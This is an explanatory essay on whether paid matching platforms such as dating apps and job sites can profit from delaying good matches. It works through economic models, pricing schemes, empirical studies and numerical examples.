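# Matching platforms paid for usage: when the platform's aims and its users' interests diverge

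## How matching platforms earn money and whose agent they are

A matching platform recommends people or organisations to each other, and both sides must accept a match. Tinder and Hinge do this for people looking for partners, and job sites do it for candidates and recruiters. Many users want to find a relationship or a job that will let them stop using the service, but many of the companies that run these services earn more the longer a user keeps searching. Some economists argue that a platform can profit by delaying good matches. Others answer that the right prices remove the motive to do so. A third group of researchers blames the habit of measuring how much people use a service instead of how much they benefit from it.

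### How a platform chooses whom to show

An online shop only has to predict what its customer will like, but on a matching platform the other side can refuse, so the software has to estimate the chance that both will accept. Computer scientists call this reciprocal recommendation. According to *Beyond Personalization* (2019), a survey of recommendation systems that serve several parties at once, RECON was the first dating recommender to use this approach. It calculated a compatibility score for each pair of users and recommended the people with the highest scores.

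Ute, Ichimura and Saito (2026), in *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable*, describe how the calculation works on Wantedly Visit, a Japanese job site where recruiters look through recommended candidates and write to the ones they like. The software estimates two probabilities and multiplies them:

chance of a match = chance that the recruiter writes × chance that the candidate replies

Wantedly's earlier software ranked candidates for each company only by the chance that a recruiter would write to them multiplied by the chance that they would answer. Suppose a recruiter has a 30% chance of writing to one engineer, who answers 10% of such messages, and a 10% chance of writing to another, who answers 60%. The products are 3% and 6%, so the second engineer ranks higher, although the recruiter prefers the first.

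*Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (Kishimoto, Takehi and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement on dating apps. A user who opens the app sees everyone who has already liked them, plus a short list of new candidates, and likes or skips each one. The app shows a new like to its recipient at their next login, and if the recipient returns it, the two can start talking. Position on the list matters because users pay less attention further down. The paper's simulations give the candidate in place *k* a weight of 1/*k*, so the fifth profile counts a fifth as much as the first.

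A platform has many candidates but only a few visible places, so its ranking largely determines whom a user can meet. Economists describe the platform's choices as a matching rule, which gives the probability that it shows each kind of user to each other kind. The obvious rule is to sort every list by the chance of mutual acceptance, but this puts the same popular people at the top of many lists, as *Matching Theory-based Recommender Systems in Online Dating* (Tomita, Togashi and Moriwaki, 2022) also points out. Less popular users may then hardly appear at all.

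### Mutual likes, lasting matches and measures of usage

The word "match" has several meanings. Dating apps use it when two users have each approved the other's profile, which is better called a mutual like. Wantedly counts a match when a recruiter writes to a candidate and the candidate replies. *Pricing Strategies for Online Dating Platforms* (Cui and Hamilton, 2022) uses the word for the start of a long-term partnership, after which the user leaves the platform. A lasting match is a relationship, hire or other pairing that ends the user's search.

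A platform can produce many mutual likes but very few lasting matches. A mutual like opens a conversation but may not lead to a date. The app records the like instantly, whereas a lasting match develops over weeks or months, mostly where the app can't record it.

The two events can also move usage in opposite directions. On a large Japanese dating platform, Kishimoto and colleagues found that users with few mutual likes were much more likely to be gone the following month, and that the first few likes made the most difference. Selection may explain part of this, since keen users both collect more likes and log in more often. A lasting match, by contrast, removes the reason to log in. A company that sees more mutual likes and fewer departures therefore cannot conclude that more people are finding partners.

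Engagement means recorded activity such as swipes, clicks, messages and minutes. Investors hear about it regularly. For example, Match Group, which owns Tinder, Hinge and OkCupid, announced its 2025 results in *Tinder Sparks Coverage, a Core Engagement Metric for Conversations, Increased 4% Y/Y*. Retention is the share of users who are still active after a set period. Kishimoto and colleagues count people who logged in during February 2025 as retained if they logged in again in March. Ute and colleagues count candidates as lost if they had been active in the four weeks before an experiment but never logged in during it.

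Neither definition distinguishes a person who left with a new partner or job from one who gave up. Kishimoto and colleagues nevertheless call retention the ultimate goal of most platforms, because it directly increases profit on a subscription service. Retention is one usage objective, a target that rises when people spend more time on the platform, visit more often, pay more or stay for more months.

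### Ways of charging

Platforms can charge at several points in a search, and the choice determines what a successful match does to their income.

| Charge | What brings in money | When income from the user stops |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | Each paid term, from a week to several months | At the end of the term in which the user cancels |
| Advertising | Each advertisement the user sees | When the user stops opening the app |
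| Boosts and paid contacts | Each purchase of extra visibility or access | When the user stops buying |
| Upfront fee | Signing the contract | Immediately; a longer search only adds costs |
| Success fee | A lasting match | After the match; an unsuccessful search earns nothing |

Large dating companies rely on the first three. Match Group describes its business in its *Form 10-K* for 2025, the annual report that US law requires of listed companies. Basic use of most of its apps is free. Subscriptions generally run from one week to six months, and subscribers pay in advance, mostly without a right to a refund. Someone who buys six months and meets a partner in the second week has already paid for the rest, so a long subscription is a little like an upfront fee, although the company still loses the renewal.

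Direct payments from users made up $3,415 million of Match Group's $3,487 million revenue in 2025, or about 98%. Nearly all the rest came from advertising. Quartr's *Match Group (MTCH) Q4 2025 earnings summary* reports about 14 million paying users and average revenue of slightly over $20 a month per paying user. A 2026 report by the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative lists Tinder Plus at $24.99 a month and Tinder Platinum at $49.99. Tinder also sells "super likes", which signal special interest, for $1.50 to $3.33 each. Hinge charges $9.99 for three "roses", the tokens a user must send to reach people in a separate feed of sought-after profiles.

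Cui and Hamilton treat the value of the advertisements on a free version as equivalent to a subscription price. Subscriptions and advertisements are both search fees, meaning that users give money or attention for each period in which they are still looking for a match.

Some traditional matchmakers still charge upfront fees. Selective Search, a high-end matchmaking firm, sells a fixed number of introductions over a defined period and advertises this as an advantage over services that profit from keeping members. Cui and Hamilton point out that a firm paid in full at the start has no remaining financial reason to work, while a firm that waits until the client finds a partner may struggle to collect. These problems partly explain the appeal of monthly billing, which requires little trust at any one time.

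Who pays the platform matters, as well as when they pay. On Wantedly Visit, companies hold the contracts whose renewal Ute and colleagues track. A candidate who finds work and leaves does not cancel one of those contracts, though having fewer candidates may make the next renewal harder to sell. On a dating app, by contrast, the person who finds a partner is often the one paying.

The resulting conflict is popularly called the "dating app paradox". In Planet Money's *The dating app paradox* (2024), a newsletter from the US broadcaster NPR, the journalist Greg Rosalsky explained that an app loses two customers when it succeeds for people who want a relationship. His prime example was Hinge, which advertises itself as "designed to be deleted". Match Group rejected the idea and told NPR that successful outcomes drive its business. Groundwork Collaborative goes much further, alleging that the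 companies deliberately engineer their apps to prevent meaningful matches. The paradox alone cannot support that charge, because it establishes a possible motive but is not evidence that the companies acted on it.

Even as an account of motive, the paradox is incomplete, because it includes the two customers who leave but not the friends who hear about the new couple and sign up. Match Group tells investors that visible success brings in new users by word of mouth, and it also warns in the same filing that failing to retain existing users could significantly harm revenue. In 2025 the company moved its strategy towards what it calls user outcomes, and it acknowledges some of the new features have reduced revenue and user numbers in the short term. It expects the change to pay off later but does not guarantee it. This is evidence that the change has a short-run cost and that the company is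 willing to bear it, although "outcomes" here need not mean lasting matches.

### The platform as an agent

Economists call this a principal-agent problem. One party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) to act for it, but the two have different interests. The problem becomes serious when the principal cannot observe what the agent does, which is known as hidden action. Moral hazard is the agent's resulting temptation to put its own interests first. A car owner who cannot judge whether a repair was necessary faces moral hazard from the mechanic.

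The hidden action on a matching platform is the ranking. Users see the profiles the software selected but never the pool it selected from. After a month without a promising date, a user might suspect the app of holding back good candidates, but a small local pool or bad photographs would produce the same experience. Cui and Hamilton describe an extreme case in which a subscription platform that somehow knew a user's perfect partner would have a financial incentive never to reveal that person.

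Adverse selection is a different problem, though popular discussion tends to confuse the two. It arises from hidden characteristics, which one side does not know about the other before they deal. Rosalsky explains it with the economist George Akerlof's example of used cars. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one won't pay the full price of a good car for either. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, so the share of bad cars rises. A dating app may deteriorate in the same way if people who lie about their intentions drive out those who want a relationship.

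That could happen even on an app whose ranking served users perfectly, so the remedies differ. Verifying profiles gives users better information about each other, but it does not show whether the platform is holding anyone back.

The principal-agent label is useful here, but it fits loosely. In the textbook version, the principal designs the contract and decides what to reward. On a dating app, the company sets the price and chooses what the ranking software should maximise, and users can accept the terms or go elsewhere. Users are principals in the sense that they depend on the platform's work, but they lack an employer's control over it.

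Users are not the platform's only principals. Match Group says its pay and benefits are designed partly to create long-term value for stockholders. A manager who raised lasting profits by slowing users' searches would be doing what shareholders hired a manager to do, but failing the users. Advertisers also have a claim, because they pay for attention. Economists use the term "common agency" when one agent answers to several principals, so there may be no single answer to whose agent the platform is.

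Users' interests also conflict with one another. A recruiter wants a few strong candidates at the top of the list, while a weaker candidate wants to be there too. When Ute and colleagues tested a ranking that gave extra exposure to candidates who had received few messages, they had to check separately that companies were not leaving as a result. A sought-after dating app user may want fewer approaches while hundreds of others want to be shown to them. No ranking can give all users what they want, so a bad result for one person is weak evidence that the platform has put its own income first.

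Not everyone on a dating app wants to leave it, either. Match Group's brands serve people looking for casual dates as well as those looking for spouses, and a long subscription may be worth the price to someone who enjoys meeting new people. The label fits best when a user wants a lasting match, pays for each month of searching and cannot inspect the ranking. A Hinge subscriber hoping to marry meets all three conditions, but a company that recruits all year does not, because it still has other vacancies to fill after each hire.

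### Twenty dollars a month

Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and gives each user a 10% chance of a lasting match every month. Users pay at the start of each month and leave when they find a partner. Let *E* be the average length of the search in months. Everyone searches for the first month, and nine in ten then continue with the same odds, so *E* = 1 + 0.9*E*, which gives *E* = 10. The average user therefore stays 10 months and pays $200. In general, a monthly chance of *q* means an average search of 1/*q* months.

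Suppose the platform then improves its ranking and the monthly chance rises to 20%. The average search falls to 5 months, and the platform collects an average of $100 per user. Doubling the monthly chance has halved the platform's income from each user, which is an example of the dating app paradox.

The calculation holds the price fixed, however. If the better service charges $40 a month, it earns $200 again, and the user finds a partner five months sooner for the same total. Anyone willing to pay $200 for the slow search should gladly pay the same for the faster one. In Cui and Hamilton's model, too, a user keeps paying as long as the price per period is no higher than the value of a partner multiplied by the rate of finding one, so doubling the rate doubles the highest price the user will accept.

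But users have to believe that their monthly chance of finding a partner is 20%. Once they are paying $40 a month, a platform that quietly let the chance slip back to 10% would collect an average of $400 from each of them, provided they stayed. A user with only one search to judge by would find the change hard to detect, because 26% of users would still be searching after six months on the fast service, compared with 53% on the slow one.

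The example also assumes that nobody gives up. Suppose instead that, at the original price of $20 a month, one in ten of those still single on the slow service quits in frustration at the end of each month, while nobody quits the fast one. The average stay on the slow service drops to about 5.3 months and the income to about $105, against $100 for the fast service. Nearly all the profit from delay disappears, even though the price hasn't changed. The percentages are invented, so we can't tell from them which case is closer to real life. The dispute is over whether platforms can make the $40 bargain credible and whether they do offer it.

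## The view that delaying good matches is profitable

The popular version of this view, as in Tech Policy Press' *Match Group Doesn't Want You to Find Love*, is the dating app paradox, which holds that an app loses customers when it finds them partners. But users can also leave without a partner, and an app that never produced a couple would soon run out of paying users. Anyone who thinks delay is profitable has to explain why users tolerate it and how much they will tolerate before they quit.

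Two economic models offer an explanation. *(Mis-)Matchmaker* (Gieselmann, 2025) describes a platform that slows people down before they find a partner. *Search, Matching, and Online Platforms* (Antler, Bird and Fershtman, 2024) describes one whose users find partners quickly, learn that the fit is poor and come back as paying customers.

### A platform that knows how sought-after everyone is

Gieselmann models a monopoly platform that serves two groups, such as men and women or workers and firms. Each user has a "type", a number for how desirable they are, and everyone agrees on the ranking. A match gives each partner a payoff equal to the product of the two types, so a type 2 user gets 4 from matching with another type 2 and 2 from matching with a type 1. The platform knows every user's type. It announces a matching rule and a search fee in advance and sticks to both.

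In each period, a few users leave for outside reasons, such as meeting someone offline. The others pay the fee, and the platform shows each of them one person from the other group. The two see each other's type, and each accepts or rejects the other. If both accept, they leave as a couple. Otherwise, they can pay again to see someone new.

Because the values multiply, users as a whole do best when 2s pair with 2s and 1s with 1s. One couple of each kind produces 8 + 2 = 10, while two mixed couples produce 4 + 4 = 8. The platform knows enough to arrange the better pairing in the first period, and everyone would accept it. It would then collect a single fee from each user.

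The platform can collect more by making suitable partners rarer, but two constraints limit how far it can go. The participation constraint is that searching must be worth at least as much to users as staying away, which is set at zero here. The acceptance constraint is that a high type rejects a low type only if continuing to search is worth at least as much as leaving with that person. If the platform makes the search too slow, high types settle for low types and stop paying.

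To find how far the platform can go, let *p* be the chance of meeting one's own type in a given period, *m* the value of that match, *s* the fee and *δ* the chance of dropping out. The value of searching, *V*, for someone who accepts only their own type is then

*V* = (1 − *δ*) × [*p* × *m* − *s* + (1 − *p*) × *V*]

The user pays *s*, gets *m* with probability *p*, and otherwise faces the same prospects again. Solving for *V* gives

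*V* = (1 − *δ*)(*p* × *m* − *s*) / [*δ* + (1 − *δ*)*p*]

The denominator is the chance that a user leaves in any period, with or without a partner, so the average stay is 1 divided by that chance.

### Two types and a fixed fee

Suppose high types have value 2 and low types have value 1. Everyone pays a fee of 0.5, the chance of dropping out is 0.1, and about 60 high types join for every 100 low types on each side of the market. If the platform immediately paired users of the same type, *p* would be 1 and everyone would stay for exactly one period.

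A low type gains 1 from matching with another low type and pays 0.5 a period, so searching is worth zero to it when *p* = 0.5. If the platform set *p* any lower, it would lose all the low types. A high type could always leave with a low type and get 2, so *V* must be at least 2. *V* equals 2 when 0.9(4*p* − 0.5) = 2(0.1 + 0.9*p*), which gives *p* = 0.36.

The platform earns the most by going to both limits. High types then meet each other in 36% of periods and stay for 2.35 periods on average, while low types meet each other in 50% of periods and stay for 1.82. Since the fee is the same in every period, income per user rises in proportion to the length of stay.

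In the remaining periods the platform shows high types and low types to each other. The high type says no, and both pay again. A low type therefore spends half the search looking at people who will turn them down. The platform knows this in advance, even though showing them attractive people can look generous. Gieselmann points out that an online shop can't do the same, because it never rejects a customer who is willing to buy.

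The number of high types in these wasted meetings must equal the number of low types. At any time the platform has about 142 high types and 182 low types on each side, and 64% of 142 and 50% of 182 are both about 91. If only 20 high types joined per 100 low types, there would be too few high types to take up half of the low types' meetings. High types would still stay for 2.35 periods, but low types would stay for only about 1.27.

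The formulas also give the platform's income if it knew nothing about its users and introduced them at random. Income in the table is per period, on one side of the market, for every 100 low types who join. The value to users is the benefit they can expect from a partner, minus the fees they pay.

| Matching rule | Average stay of high and low types | Platform's income | Value to a high and a low type |
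|---|---|---|---|
| Like with like at once | 1 and 1 | 72 | 3.15 and 0.45 |
| Random | 2.05 and 1.63 | 129 | 2.26 and 0.10 |
| Most profitable | 2.35 and 1.82 | 146 | 2.00 and 0 |

The platform gets most of its gain from not sorting people. It gains a further 17 by using data about users, which leaves them worse off than if it had known nothing about them. This is unsettling because one would expect better data to shorten the search. Gieselmann proves more generally that, with more than one type of user, random matching is almost never the most profitable rule. A platform that can sort people therefore has a financial reason to collect data about them, but whether users benefit depends on how it uses the data.

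The table also suggests that an outside researcher who knew only the length of searches would struggle to tell deliberate delay from a useless recommender. A high type stays for 2.35 periods under deliberate delay and 2.05 with a useless recommender.

Compared with immediate pairing, users lose 115 in total and the platform gains 74. The remaining 41 is lost because people who search longer have more time to drop out. The share of high types who leave without finding a partner on the platform rises from 10% to 24%, and the share of low types rises from 10% to 18%.

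Dropping out also limits the profit from delay. If 30% of users dropped out in each period instead of 10%, high types would stay for only 1.29 periods and low types for 1.17, and delay would raise income by about 22% instead of doubling it. A platform can profit from delaying matches only if its users have few other ways to meet someone and don't tire quickly.

### Couples who pair off badly

So far, both people in every couple are of the same type, and the only loss is time. That changes when high types are more common, for example when equal numbers of both types join. To keep high types waiting for 2.35 periods, the platform would then have to show low types so many people who reject them that the low types would stop paying.

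The solution is to let a few low types match with high types. The platform keeps high types indifferent between accepting a low type and continuing to search, and in equilibrium they accept about one in nine of the low types they meet. The chance of a partner worth 2 makes low types willing to search longer, so they stay for 2.05 periods instead of 1.82. Out of 100 high types who join, about 67 leave with another high type, 13 with a low type and 20 with nobody. Gieselmann therefore counts delayed matches and mismatched pairs as separate losses.

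The loss from mismatched pairs is less certain than the loss from delay, because it depends on the assumption that partners' values multiply. If each partner simply received the other's type, two mixed couples would be worth as much in total as two sorted ones, and the only loss would come from delay. Real users also don't all rank potential partners the same way. *Search Frictions and Sorting in Two-Sided Markets* (Yoo, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on a dating platform where users normally had to pay to learn whether someone was interested in them. Users who were given this information for free ended up in matches with people less like themselves. A match between dissimilar people may therefore result from easier search, so it is poor evidence that a platform steered them wrong.

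Well-sorted couples are also poor evidence that a platform serves its users well. In the example with 60 high types per 100 low types, nobody leaves with the wrong type, yet searches last about twice as long as they need to. An earlier version of the paper, Gieselmann's *(Mis-)Matchmaker* (2024), notes that the efficient pairing can even come with the longest search. A 2010 study by Hitsch, Hortaçsu and Ariely found that matches in online dating were approximately efficient and stable. Gieselmann objects that their data predate the large apps. Even with new data, a finding about who pairs with whom could not rule out delay.

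### Customers who come back

A platform can also profit from matches that happen quickly and then fail. Antler and colleagues place everyone's tastes on a circle instead of treating some people as more desirable than others, and two people suit each other better the closer together they are. The platform can tell whether two users are within a certain distance of each other, and it introduces only those who are. It can't tell a decent match from an excellent one within that distance.

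The couple leave the platform and learn more about how well they fit by spending time together. They recognize a bad fit quickly but take longer to tell a good one from a great one. Once they know, either can end the relationship and pay a fee to search again. The first search is free, so all the platform's income comes from people whose relationships have failed.

Let *c* be the share of couples who stay together, which Antler and colleagues call the conversion rate. The average user goes through 1/*c* relationships, of which the last one endures, and so returns 1/*c* − 1 times:

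income per user = (1/*c* − 1) × return fee

The average user returns 1.5 times if 40% of couples last, once if half last, and 0.25 times if 80% last. If every couple stayed together, no users would return, and the platform would earn nothing from repeat use.

The platform can't simply aim for as many break-ups as possible, since people return only if they expect to find someone better. A high fee also leads some of them to stay with a partner they would otherwise have left. Antler and colleagues show that one fee balances the extra money from each return against the returns lost. When users are extremely patient, about half of all couples split up and come back at that fee.

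If the platform introduces people faster, a user in a mediocre relationship knows they can find another partner soon and becomes choosier. More couples then split up, more people pay to return, and profit rises.

Better information about fit makes returning to the platform more attractive, because the next introduction will be better. But it also means that users already have better partners, which gives them less reason to return. Antler and colleagues prove that the second effect is always larger in their model, so fewer couples split up and profit falls.

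An example with very patient users shows the sizes involved, because the time spent searching then hardly matters and the formulas become simple. All values and fees are expressed as amounts per year for the rest of a user's life. A perfect partner is worth 1 and the worst partner the platform would introduce is worth 0.2, with all values in between equally likely. The most profitable return fee is 0.1, and at that fee users keep any partner worth at least 0.6. Someone whose partner is worth exactly 0.6 gains nothing by going back, because the search would end with a partner worth 0.8 on average but would cost 0.1 for this return and an average of 0.1 for later ones. Half of all introductions are worth at least 0.6, so the average user returns once and the platform earns 0.1 per user.

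Then the platform learns to screen out everyone worth less than 0.6. If the fee stays the same, users raise the minimum they will accept to about 0.72, but 71% of introductions now meet it. The average number of returns drops to 0.41 and income to 0.04. The platform does best to halve the fee, so that half of the couples once again come back and income rises to 0.05, half of what it was before the screening. A newcomer can now expect 0.85 instead of 0.7, so each user gains 0.15 while the platform loses 0.05.

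Both kinds of improvement therefore help users who are patient enough, directly and because the platform responds by cutting its fee. Faster search also benefits the platform, but Antler and colleagues expect it to spend too little on speed because it ignores the users' share of the benefit. They suggest that a subsidy might be justified. For information, they conclude that the platform has no reason to improve its knowledge of who suits whom, or even to use all the knowledge it already has.

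The finding about speed is less robust than the finding about information. Most dating apps charge by the month, whereas the fee in the model covers a whole search, however long it takes. Antler and colleagues reply that users care about the total they expect to pay, not how it is billed. That reply holds for better information, which does not change how long a search lasts. But faster introductions shorten the search, so the platform would have to raise its monthly price to collect the same amount per search. If the price stayed at $20 a month, users would come back more often but pay less per search, so total revenue could rise or fall.

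Antler and colleagues extend the argument to hiring. Employers and new workers also learn how well they suit each other only after the hire, and a job site can charge again when the job doesn't last. A little advertising income strengthens the platform's motive to delay good matches, because each returning user then also brings in money from advertisers. The platform lowers its fee to attract more of these users.

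In both models, users should get plenty of introductions but rather few good ones. This is true even though Gieselmann's platform slows the search down and this one speeds it up, because Gieselmann's users meet somebody in every period while they wait for somebody suitable.

Many users would recognise that description, but it fits other explanations too. In *What Happens When Dating Goes Online?*, Ershov, Fong and Yildirim compared US counties with more and less online dating. When people used desktop websites, from 2002 to 2013, 1% more visits raised divorce rates by 0.50%. That is roughly what one would expect if easier search makes people choosier about the partners they have. But for mobile apps between 2017 and 2023, 1% more use lowered the divorce rate by 0.33% and the marriage rate by 0.40%. The fall in marriages could mean that app relationships break up before they get that far,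 and it also leaves fewer people to divorce.

Another version of the study, *Effects of Online Dating Apps on Marital and Health Outcomes* (2026), suggests that mobile apps made searching easier and the pool larger but probably gave users less reliable signals of who would suit them. Antler and colleagues say a platform would choose this combination. However, swiping quickly through photographs could also produce it, even if nobody chose it for profit.

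The clearest experimental evidence that ranking for revenue can reduce matches comes from hiring. *How Do Intermediaries Shape Labor Market Efficiency?* (Haanwinckel, Sahni and Waisman, 2025) reports an experiment with 465,000 employers, run with a large job platform. When the platform moved workers with a premium membership to the top of the search results, employers gave them more attention and overall hiring fell by 0.9%. The effect is small, and the platform's motive differed from the one in the models. It was selling prominence, and the lost hires were a side effect.

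### How much depends on the assumptions

Both models assume that the platform is a monopoly. The dating market isn't quite one, although Groundwork Collaborative's *Love Behind the Paywall* reports that two companies, Match Group and Bumble, control most of it. Gieselmann defends the assumption by arguing that a new platform is worth joining only if others join too, and cites research in which users treated Tinder and Bumble as almost unrelated products. If that is right, each app has something like a monopoly over its own users' search. The assumption matters more for Antler and colleagues, because their platform makes money only if people whose relationships fail return to it, and it loses income whenever one of them tries a rival app instead.

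A stranger assumption is that Gieselmann's platform announces its matching rule and keeps to it, so users know their odds. High types know they will meet another high type 36% of the time, and they pay anyway because the alternative is worse. Since nobody has deceived them, the model is not a case of moral hazard in the strict sense. Delay is profitable here because the platform has market power and a limited ability to charge for good matches.

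Real apps hide their ranking, so the platform could deliver worse odds than it promised. Users who suspected this would pay less or stay away. Secrecy could therefore make the delay longer than in the model or make the business less profitable, depending on how well users can judge their own chances.

Gieselmann also requires the platform to show each user someone in every period whenever enough people are available, on the grounds that apps need a constant supply of new faces to hold users' attention. This requirement is why the platform needs so many pointless introductions, but it also protects high types. Each time the platform shows them a low type, they have the option of settling, so it must keep the value of their search at 2 or more. If it could show them nobody, it could push that value down to zero. In the example, they would then meet a suitable partner in only 12.5% of periods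 and stay for 4.7 periods instead of 2.35. The assumption is reasonable, since an app that showed users nobody for weeks would presumably lose their attention, and relaxing it would strengthen the case that delay is profitable.

The steady-state assumption is a more serious weakness. Both models fix the number of new users who arrive in each period, so a platform that treats people badly gets as many newcomers as one that treats them well. If successful couples bring in new users by word of mouth, as Match Group tells its investors, delay loses income in a way that neither model includes. In the example, delay doubles the income from each person who joins, so it remains profitable unless it drives away about half of the newcomers or more.

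The doubling depends on holding the fee at 0.5. If the platform charged 1, the most a low type would pay for a guaranteed match, and paired everyone at once, it would earn about 144, compared with 146 from delay at the lower fee. Gieselmann shows that a platform that must charge everyone the same price still prefers some delay as long as it wants to keep both types, but a platform that can charge each type a high enough fee has no such motive. The introduction to Gieselmann's 2024 paper called assortative matching strictly suboptimal for the platform, but the 2025 version limits the claim to platforms that rely on advertising or can't charge high fees.

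Pricing matters just as much for returning customers. In the example with patient users, better information was worth 0.15 to each newcomer and cost the platform 0.05. The platform rejected it only because newcomers search for free. If it could charge them for a better first introduction, it would profit from providing one.

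## The view that the right prices remove the motive to delay

Delay doubles the income of Gieselmann's platform only because its fee is low. In the example with 60 high types for every 100 low types, everyone pays 0.5 per period, although a suitable partner is worth 4 to a high type and 1 to a low type. If the platform charged high types 4 and low types 1 and introduced everyone to a suitable partner immediately, it would earn 306, compared with at most 146 from delay at the low fee.

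Delay and mismatch shrink the total value of the matches. A platform that collects the full value of every match bears all of that loss, so it wants to make the total as large as possible, while a platform on a low fixed fee bears little of it. Gieselmann proves that if the two sides of the market are alike and the platform can charge each type as much as it likes, the platform earns the most from assortative matching in the first period, with each user paying the "search fee" only once.

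Delay can stop working at a fee below the full value of a partner. In the example, high types turn down low types only if their own fee is below about 1.78. Above that, they would rather leave with a low type than pay again, so the platform can't prolong their search by showing them low types.

But prices that remove the motive for delay can also take away what users gain from the platform. At fees of 4 and 1, users pay the full value of a partner and keep nothing. Under the low fee, high types keep 2 each, even with the delays.

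### Users who can hide their type

The platform in Gieselmann's model can charge each user the right fee because it knows how sought-after they are. If it didn't know, more sought-after users could pose as less sought-after ones and pay the lower fee. Sellers in other markets prevent this by making the cheap version worse. An airline, for example, may keep its cheapest seats uncomfortable so that business travellers don't buy them. One might expect a matching platform to fill its cheap membership with unsuitable introductions for the same reason.

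Wittbrodt (2026), in *Optimal Platforms for Search and Matching*, shows that this can backfire. In the model, a platform offers a menu of options, each combining a regular fee with a search pool, the mix of high and low types a member will meet. Members know their own type, choose an option, and can switch or leave whenever they are single. They meet at random times and see each other's type. If both accept, they form a couple and bargain over what they produce together. Couples eventually split up for outside reasons, and both members search again.

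As in Gieselmann's model, types are complementary, meaning that a high type gains more than a low type does from having a high partner. Suppose two low types produce 1 together, a mixed couple produces 2, and two high types produce 4. Two high types and two low types then produce 5 in total if they pair with their own type, and 4 if they form mixed couples.

Suppose one unit of output is worth $60 a month and very patient members spend a third of their time in a couple. There are again 60 high types and 100 low types. If the pools are fully sorted, a low type gets $30 a month while in a couple, which averages $10 over all months, so the platform can charge a low type $10. A high type gets $120 a month while in a couple, which averages $40.

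But the platform can't charge high types $40. A high type who chose the cheap option would produce $120 a month with each low partner, bargain for $66 of it, and average $22, or $12 after the $10 fee. The platform must let honest high types keep $12 as well, so it can charge them only $28. Economists call the $12 an information rent, because high types receive it only while the platform can't identify them.

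Suppose the platform mixes the pools so that half of the high types' meetings are with low types. Every meeting has two sides, so 30% of the low types' meetings must be with high types.

| | Sorted pools | Mixed pools |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of membership to a low type | $10 | $12 |
| Average value of membership to a high type | $40 | $31.60 |
| What a high type would keep by posing as low | $12 | $15.60 |
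| Fee for a low type | $10 | $12 |
| Fee for a high type | $28 | $16 |
| Platform's monthly income | $2,680 | $2,160 |

Mixing costs the platform money in two ways. It lowers the total value of all memberships from $3,400 to $3,100, because mixed couples produce less. It also gives high types more reason to pose as low types. A disguised high type produces $60 more than a real low type would with a low partner, and $120 more with a high partner, so each high type the platform adds to the cheap pool makes that pool more tempting to other high types. The sorted cheap pool contains only low types, so the platform can't make it any less tempting by changing who is in it.

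If high and low types reject each other, mixing them wastes meetings, and the platform loses again. Wittbrodt concludes that a platform serving both types earns most from fully sorted pools, as long as low types are willing to accept each other.

### Charging people only while they search

In this example, members pay every month, whether or not they have a partner. Wittbrodt finds that sorted pools remain the most profitable even if the platform charges only single members, as dating apps in effect do.

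Members in the example are single two-thirds of the time, so the platform could charge low types $15 and high types $42 for each month of searching and earn the same $2,680. If it made the pools worse to keep members single longer, it would collect the fee in more months, but members would no longer pay as much per month. This is the reverse of the $40 bargain in the opening section.

Cui and Hamilton reach a less reassuring conclusion about monthly billing, which they compare with a single price for the whole search. When an extra user costs the platform almost nothing, the single price earns at least as much as the subscription. If users also lose patience faster than they find partners, the platform matches a larger share of them under the single price. A platform with a single price shows each user the most likely partners first, whereas a subscription platform shows the least likely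 first.

The two models give different results for subscriptions because they make different assumptions about what subscribers know. In Wittbrodt's model, members know exactly what kind of people they will meet, while Cui and Hamilton's subscribers know only the average chance of a match across everyone they could be shown. These subscribers don't realise that the platform shows them the worst prospects first, so it can collect more monthly fees by delaying good matches.

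The single price gives the platform only a modest reason to match users quickly. The platform gains from showing the best candidates first because this lowers its running costs, but Cui and Hamilton themselves expect those costs to be small online.

### Where Wittbrodt's result fails

The platform may prefer to exclude low types. Each one it serves brings in $10, but while the cheap option exists, the platform has to charge every high type $12 less than the full $40, because they would otherwise buy the cheap option. Once there are more than about 83 high types per 100 low types, the platform earns more by closing the cheap option and charging high types the full price. Everyone still on the platform meets suitable people without delay, but the platform may exclude more than half of its potential members.

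A second difficulty is that low types in mixed pools may refuse each other in the hope of meeting a high type. They then stay single for longer, so high types find more people available. In one of Wittbrodt's numerical examples, two low types produce only 0.01, a mixed couple 0.5 and two high types 1. The platform earns about 55% more by making nine in ten meetings mixed than it could from any sorted arrangement, although sorted pools would produce slightly more output. In another example, mixing raises output by about 4%, so mixing isn't always harmful.

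To rule out such delay, Wittbrodt imposes a condition on how much couples produce and how quickly people match. The condition is stricter than it looks. If members are very patient and a couple's possible outputs are 1, 2 and 4, the average search must last at least one and a half times as long as the average relationship. Even with the most favourable outputs, it must last at least half as long. Impatience relaxes the requirement, but if relationships last ten years on average and people discount the future by 5% a year, searches must still average more than three years. When the condition fails, sorted pools may still be the most profitable choice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The theorem therefore fits casual dating or short work contracts better than marriage.

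The result also depends on the platform having no control over how often people meet. If it can slow down the cheap option, it has the same motive as the airline to do so, because slower introductions make the cheap option less attractive to high types without affecting the expensive one. Wittbrodt shows that when high and low types reject each other, the most profitable platform of this kind that serves both gives high types the fastest possible search and may slow the search of low types. It does this to protect the price of the better membership, whereas Gieselmann's platform delays people to collect more fees from them.

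Real apps sell speed and visibility. Groundwork Collaborative's *Swipe Right to Pay* (2026) reports that Tinder Gold came with five super likes a day when it launched in 2017 and now includes two a week, while users who don't subscribe get one a month. Tinder's more expensive plans also give a subscriber's likes priority. These limits are consistent with slowing the cheaper options to sell the more expensive ones, but an app might also limit super likes to stop people from sending them to everyone.

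### What platforms can charge in practice

The case for efficient pricing is weaker if a platform has to charge everyone the same fee. In Gieselmann's model, such a platform never immediately pairs everyone with their own type if it serves both types. The harm can be mixed couples rather than delay. In the earlier example, the best single fee is 1.6. The platform pairs all 60 high types with low types and the other 40 low types with each other, so most couples are mixed. A low type then has a 60% chance of a partner worth 2 and a 40% chance of one worth 1, which makes the introduction worth 1.6. High types accept too, because they get 2 and would have to pay another 1.6 to continue, so nobody waits.

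| What the platform can charge | Most profitable rule | Platform's income | Total left for users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to high types, 1 to low types | Like with like at once | 306 | 0 |
| One fee of its choice (1.6) | High types with low types at once | 230 | 22 |
| A fixed fee of 0.5 | Delay | 146 | 120 |

The table shows why removing delay may not make users better off. The total value of the matches is highest in the top row, but users keep the most in the bottom row. Wittbrodt's high types do better than those in the top row because they can hide their type, while the low types again keep nothing.

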